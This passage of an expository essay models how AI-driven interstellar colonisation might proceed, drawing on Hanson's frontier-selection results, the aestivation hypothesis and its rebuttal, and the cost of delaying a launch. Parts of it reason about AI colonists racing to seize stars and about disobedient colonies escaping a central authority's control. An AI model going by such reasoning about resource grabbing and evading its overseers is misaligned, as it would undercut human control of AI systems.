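3. It spends its resources on launching new seeds.
4. The seeds travel x light-years at speed v, and many fail on the way.
5. The survivors land and repeat the cycle.

If landing takes no time, one cycle takes T = s + x/v years. The frontier advances at x/T, which is slower than the seeds' speed v because the colonists stop for s years in each cycle.

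At the leading edge, on average one seed from each colony survives. If more survived, some colonists could launch earlier or aim further, accept heavier losses, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out.

The next table is an invented example in which seeds fly at half the speed of light and one in ten survives each 10 light-years. Each row shows how far a colony can send its seeds and still expect one to survive.

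| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Distance (light-years) | Years per cycle | Frontier speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 40 | 130 | 31% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 50 | 200 | 25% |

Colonists who stop for 30 years outcompete the rest. Those who stop for 50 years launch ten times as many seeds, but after 10,000 years they are about 256 light-years behind and find that others took the good stars more than 700 years earlier. The best time to leave is as growth slows, a result Hanson proved in general for seeds that face a constant risk per light-year.

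Tough seeds are also valuable in this race. Hanson found that if the risk is constant, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

### Speed without patience

An AI doesn't need patience in the usual sense to win this race. One that simply wanted to launch good seeds quickly could stay ahead of one content to spend 1,000 years perfecting its first colony. Even an AI with a discount rate of 0.5 a year can spread across the galaxy in 50-year hops.

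Hanson found that colonists in the wave have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with it. But they discount returns that fall behind, as returns at any fixed place eventually do. In one example, the loss rate is 0.23 per light-year. The frontier takes three years to advance one light-year and a seed takes two, which leaves one year of colony growth to make up for the losses over each light-year. The colony must therefore be growing at 23% a year when it launches. The colonists' discount rate for returns at a fixed star is also 23%, because otherwise they would do better to launch earlier or later.

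Selection at the frontier can therefore keep local discount rates high forever. Hanson used this result to suggest that a wave of colonists might already have passed us. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the frontier, and large projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, might take too long to be worthwhile. This would fit a survey he cited, which found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of the light from each of 230 nearby Sun-like stars.

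The explanation works only if such projects are slow. If colonists could capture a star's output within about 40 years, a discount rate of 23% wouldn't stop them. Hanson's model also predicts evidence that astronomers could look for, including a wall of activity at some distance, a shortage of resources that support fast growth, and the remains of failed seeds. He warned that slower colonists might follow the first wave and use what it left behind. Their territory would be less than half as large as the first wave's only if they traveled at less than about 79% of its speed.

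### Those who stay behind

A decade later, Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described how the burned region could fill up again. Colonists might leave a few people at each star with a tiny share of the resources. This would hardly slow the race, so selection against it would be weak. Those who stayed could develop the star and resettle abandoned ones nearby, and the region would become "lively and full". Hanson tentatively suggested that the untouched appearance of the sky might still be consistent with an earlier wave, perhaps if powerful weapons had made settled colonies hide.

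Selection would have barely affected the preferences that determined what settlers did with their stars. Some might be patient builders, and others might have no long-term plans. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

He also explained when a central authority could prevent the race. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun any colonists who disobey. That becomes much harder after growth slows. Suppose disobedient colonists leave at 90% of light speed and pursuers follow ten years later at 99%. If neither group stops, the pursuers need 100 years to catch up, when both are 99 light-years from home. A sole ruler that wanted to control its colonies would therefore have to fix their goals before they left.

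### Colonists with other aims

The race would matter less if colonists could compete without giving up their other goals. Groups could expand as fast as their rivals at first, then pursue what they really valued once they were safe. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012.

Extra goals should slow a probe very little. The probe must already carry designs, star maps and the software to run a colony, so instructions for what to do after the race would add almost no mass. If these instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away about four days late. These disadvantages also have limited time to accumulate, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Error correction could also keep the original goals from drifting.

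Colonists might not need to postpone much enjoyment during the race, although postponing all of it until the end would require enormous patience. Launching a trillion of the 5 kg probes used for the break-even rates would take about four hours of the Sun's output, leaving the rest of the year's output for other purposes.

Rivals could still use more and more resources to compete. Neither of Hanson's works on the frontier estimates what share of a star's resources the race would consume. Greater speed soon brings little benefit, since going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves 33 days on a 10-light-year trip. But rivals might also send more and more probes to fight over each star, and the resources used this way have no obvious limit.

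### Patience and waiting

A patient civilization may prefer to wait, so selection for patience would not necessarily lead to widespread visible activity. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations might be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. Computing takes less energy in the cold, and in about 1.4 trillion years the universe's background temperature will have fallen to its final value of around 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. They estimated that each joule could then support about 10^30 times as much computing as it can today.

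In this scenario, a civilization first expands to secure raw materials, then shuts down almost everything. It must be coordinated well enough to keep impatient members from using up the energy early, and it must be able to defend its territory.

A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 5 × 10^−11. An AI would wait for it only if its total discount rate, including its risk of destruction, were lower than that. At such a rate, the weight it gave a future benefit would take at least 14 billion years of delay to halve. An AI that discounted only for time spent thinking could avoid that discounting by sleeping, but its yearly risk of destruction would still have to be below one in 20 billion.

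Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the main physical reason for waiting is mistaken. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that the disorder must go into the background radiation, in which case a colder background would help. But the universe today is full of objects far from equilibrium that can absorb disorder. A civilization with a hot object and a cold one, for example, can run an ideal engine between them to power the erasure and move the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, whatever the background temperature.

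Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. If it then had one store of heat at 300 kelvin, by their formula it could erase about 1,060 times as many bits by waiting for the background to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.003 kelvin.

Until then, a patient civilization has good reason to stop natural processes from wasting resources. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe adds to the incentive to control as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. They add, perhaps not entirely seriously, that a civilization able to make dark matter might use it to store mass until needed. A patient civilization could therefore still be hard to detect, but waiting for a colder universe is a poor reason to leave ordinary stars burning.

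### What a year of delay costs

Even if computing did not become more efficient over time, a patient AI would lose very little by launching later. Light that leaves today can reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the fraction of reachable volume lost each year is three times the fraction of distance lost, or about one part in 5.5 billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the volume, and a billion years about 17%.

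An AI that discounts at 1% a year loses about 1% of a mission's value by postponing it for a year, roughly 55 million times the share that a very patient AI loses. Among AIs that find a mission worthwhile, moderately impatient ones may therefore launch before very patient ones.

A patient AI could also easily justify more preparation. If a year of testing raised its chance of success from 99% to 99.0001%, the gain would be several thousand times larger than the loss from the delay. But this explains waiting only while the AI can still improve its probes. After that, it loses resources every year it waits and saves almost nothing by keeping the launch energy, so a silence of hundreds of millions of years would need another explanation.

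### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Waiting means losing a much larger share of the available stars when someone else might take them first. Suppose two AIs start at opposite edges of a flat, uniform galaxy 100,000 light-years wide and expand at nearly the speed of light. If they start together, they meet in the middle. If one starts 1,000 years late, the border moves about 500 light-years towards the late AI near the centre and further at the edges, and that AI loses around 1.5% of its half of the galaxy. Without a rival, the same delay would mean losing about 0.00002% of the reachable universe.

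If there is a one-in-100-million chance each year that a rival civilization will expand into the same territory and claim it, the expected loss from that risk alone is about 55 times the loss from the expansion of the universe. The AI may also get little warning, because probes that leave a star 1,000 light-years away at 99% of light speed arrive only ten years after the light from their launch.

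How much the AI should hurry depends on whether the first arrival can keep what it takes. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. If so, the loss from starting late is permanent. If conquest is easy, an early colony is less valuable, and the AI might do better to build up its strength at home. Sandberg and colleagues accept that aestivation fails as an explanation if colonists can't reliably protect their territory, since a sleeping civilization would lose everything.

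A patient AI could also claim stars early and use them later. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that a civilization can keep most of its activity at home while sending nearby stars probes and seed systems that require few resources. Rivalry would make such an AI launch sooner, but its colonies might remain small and dark until it wanted the energy.
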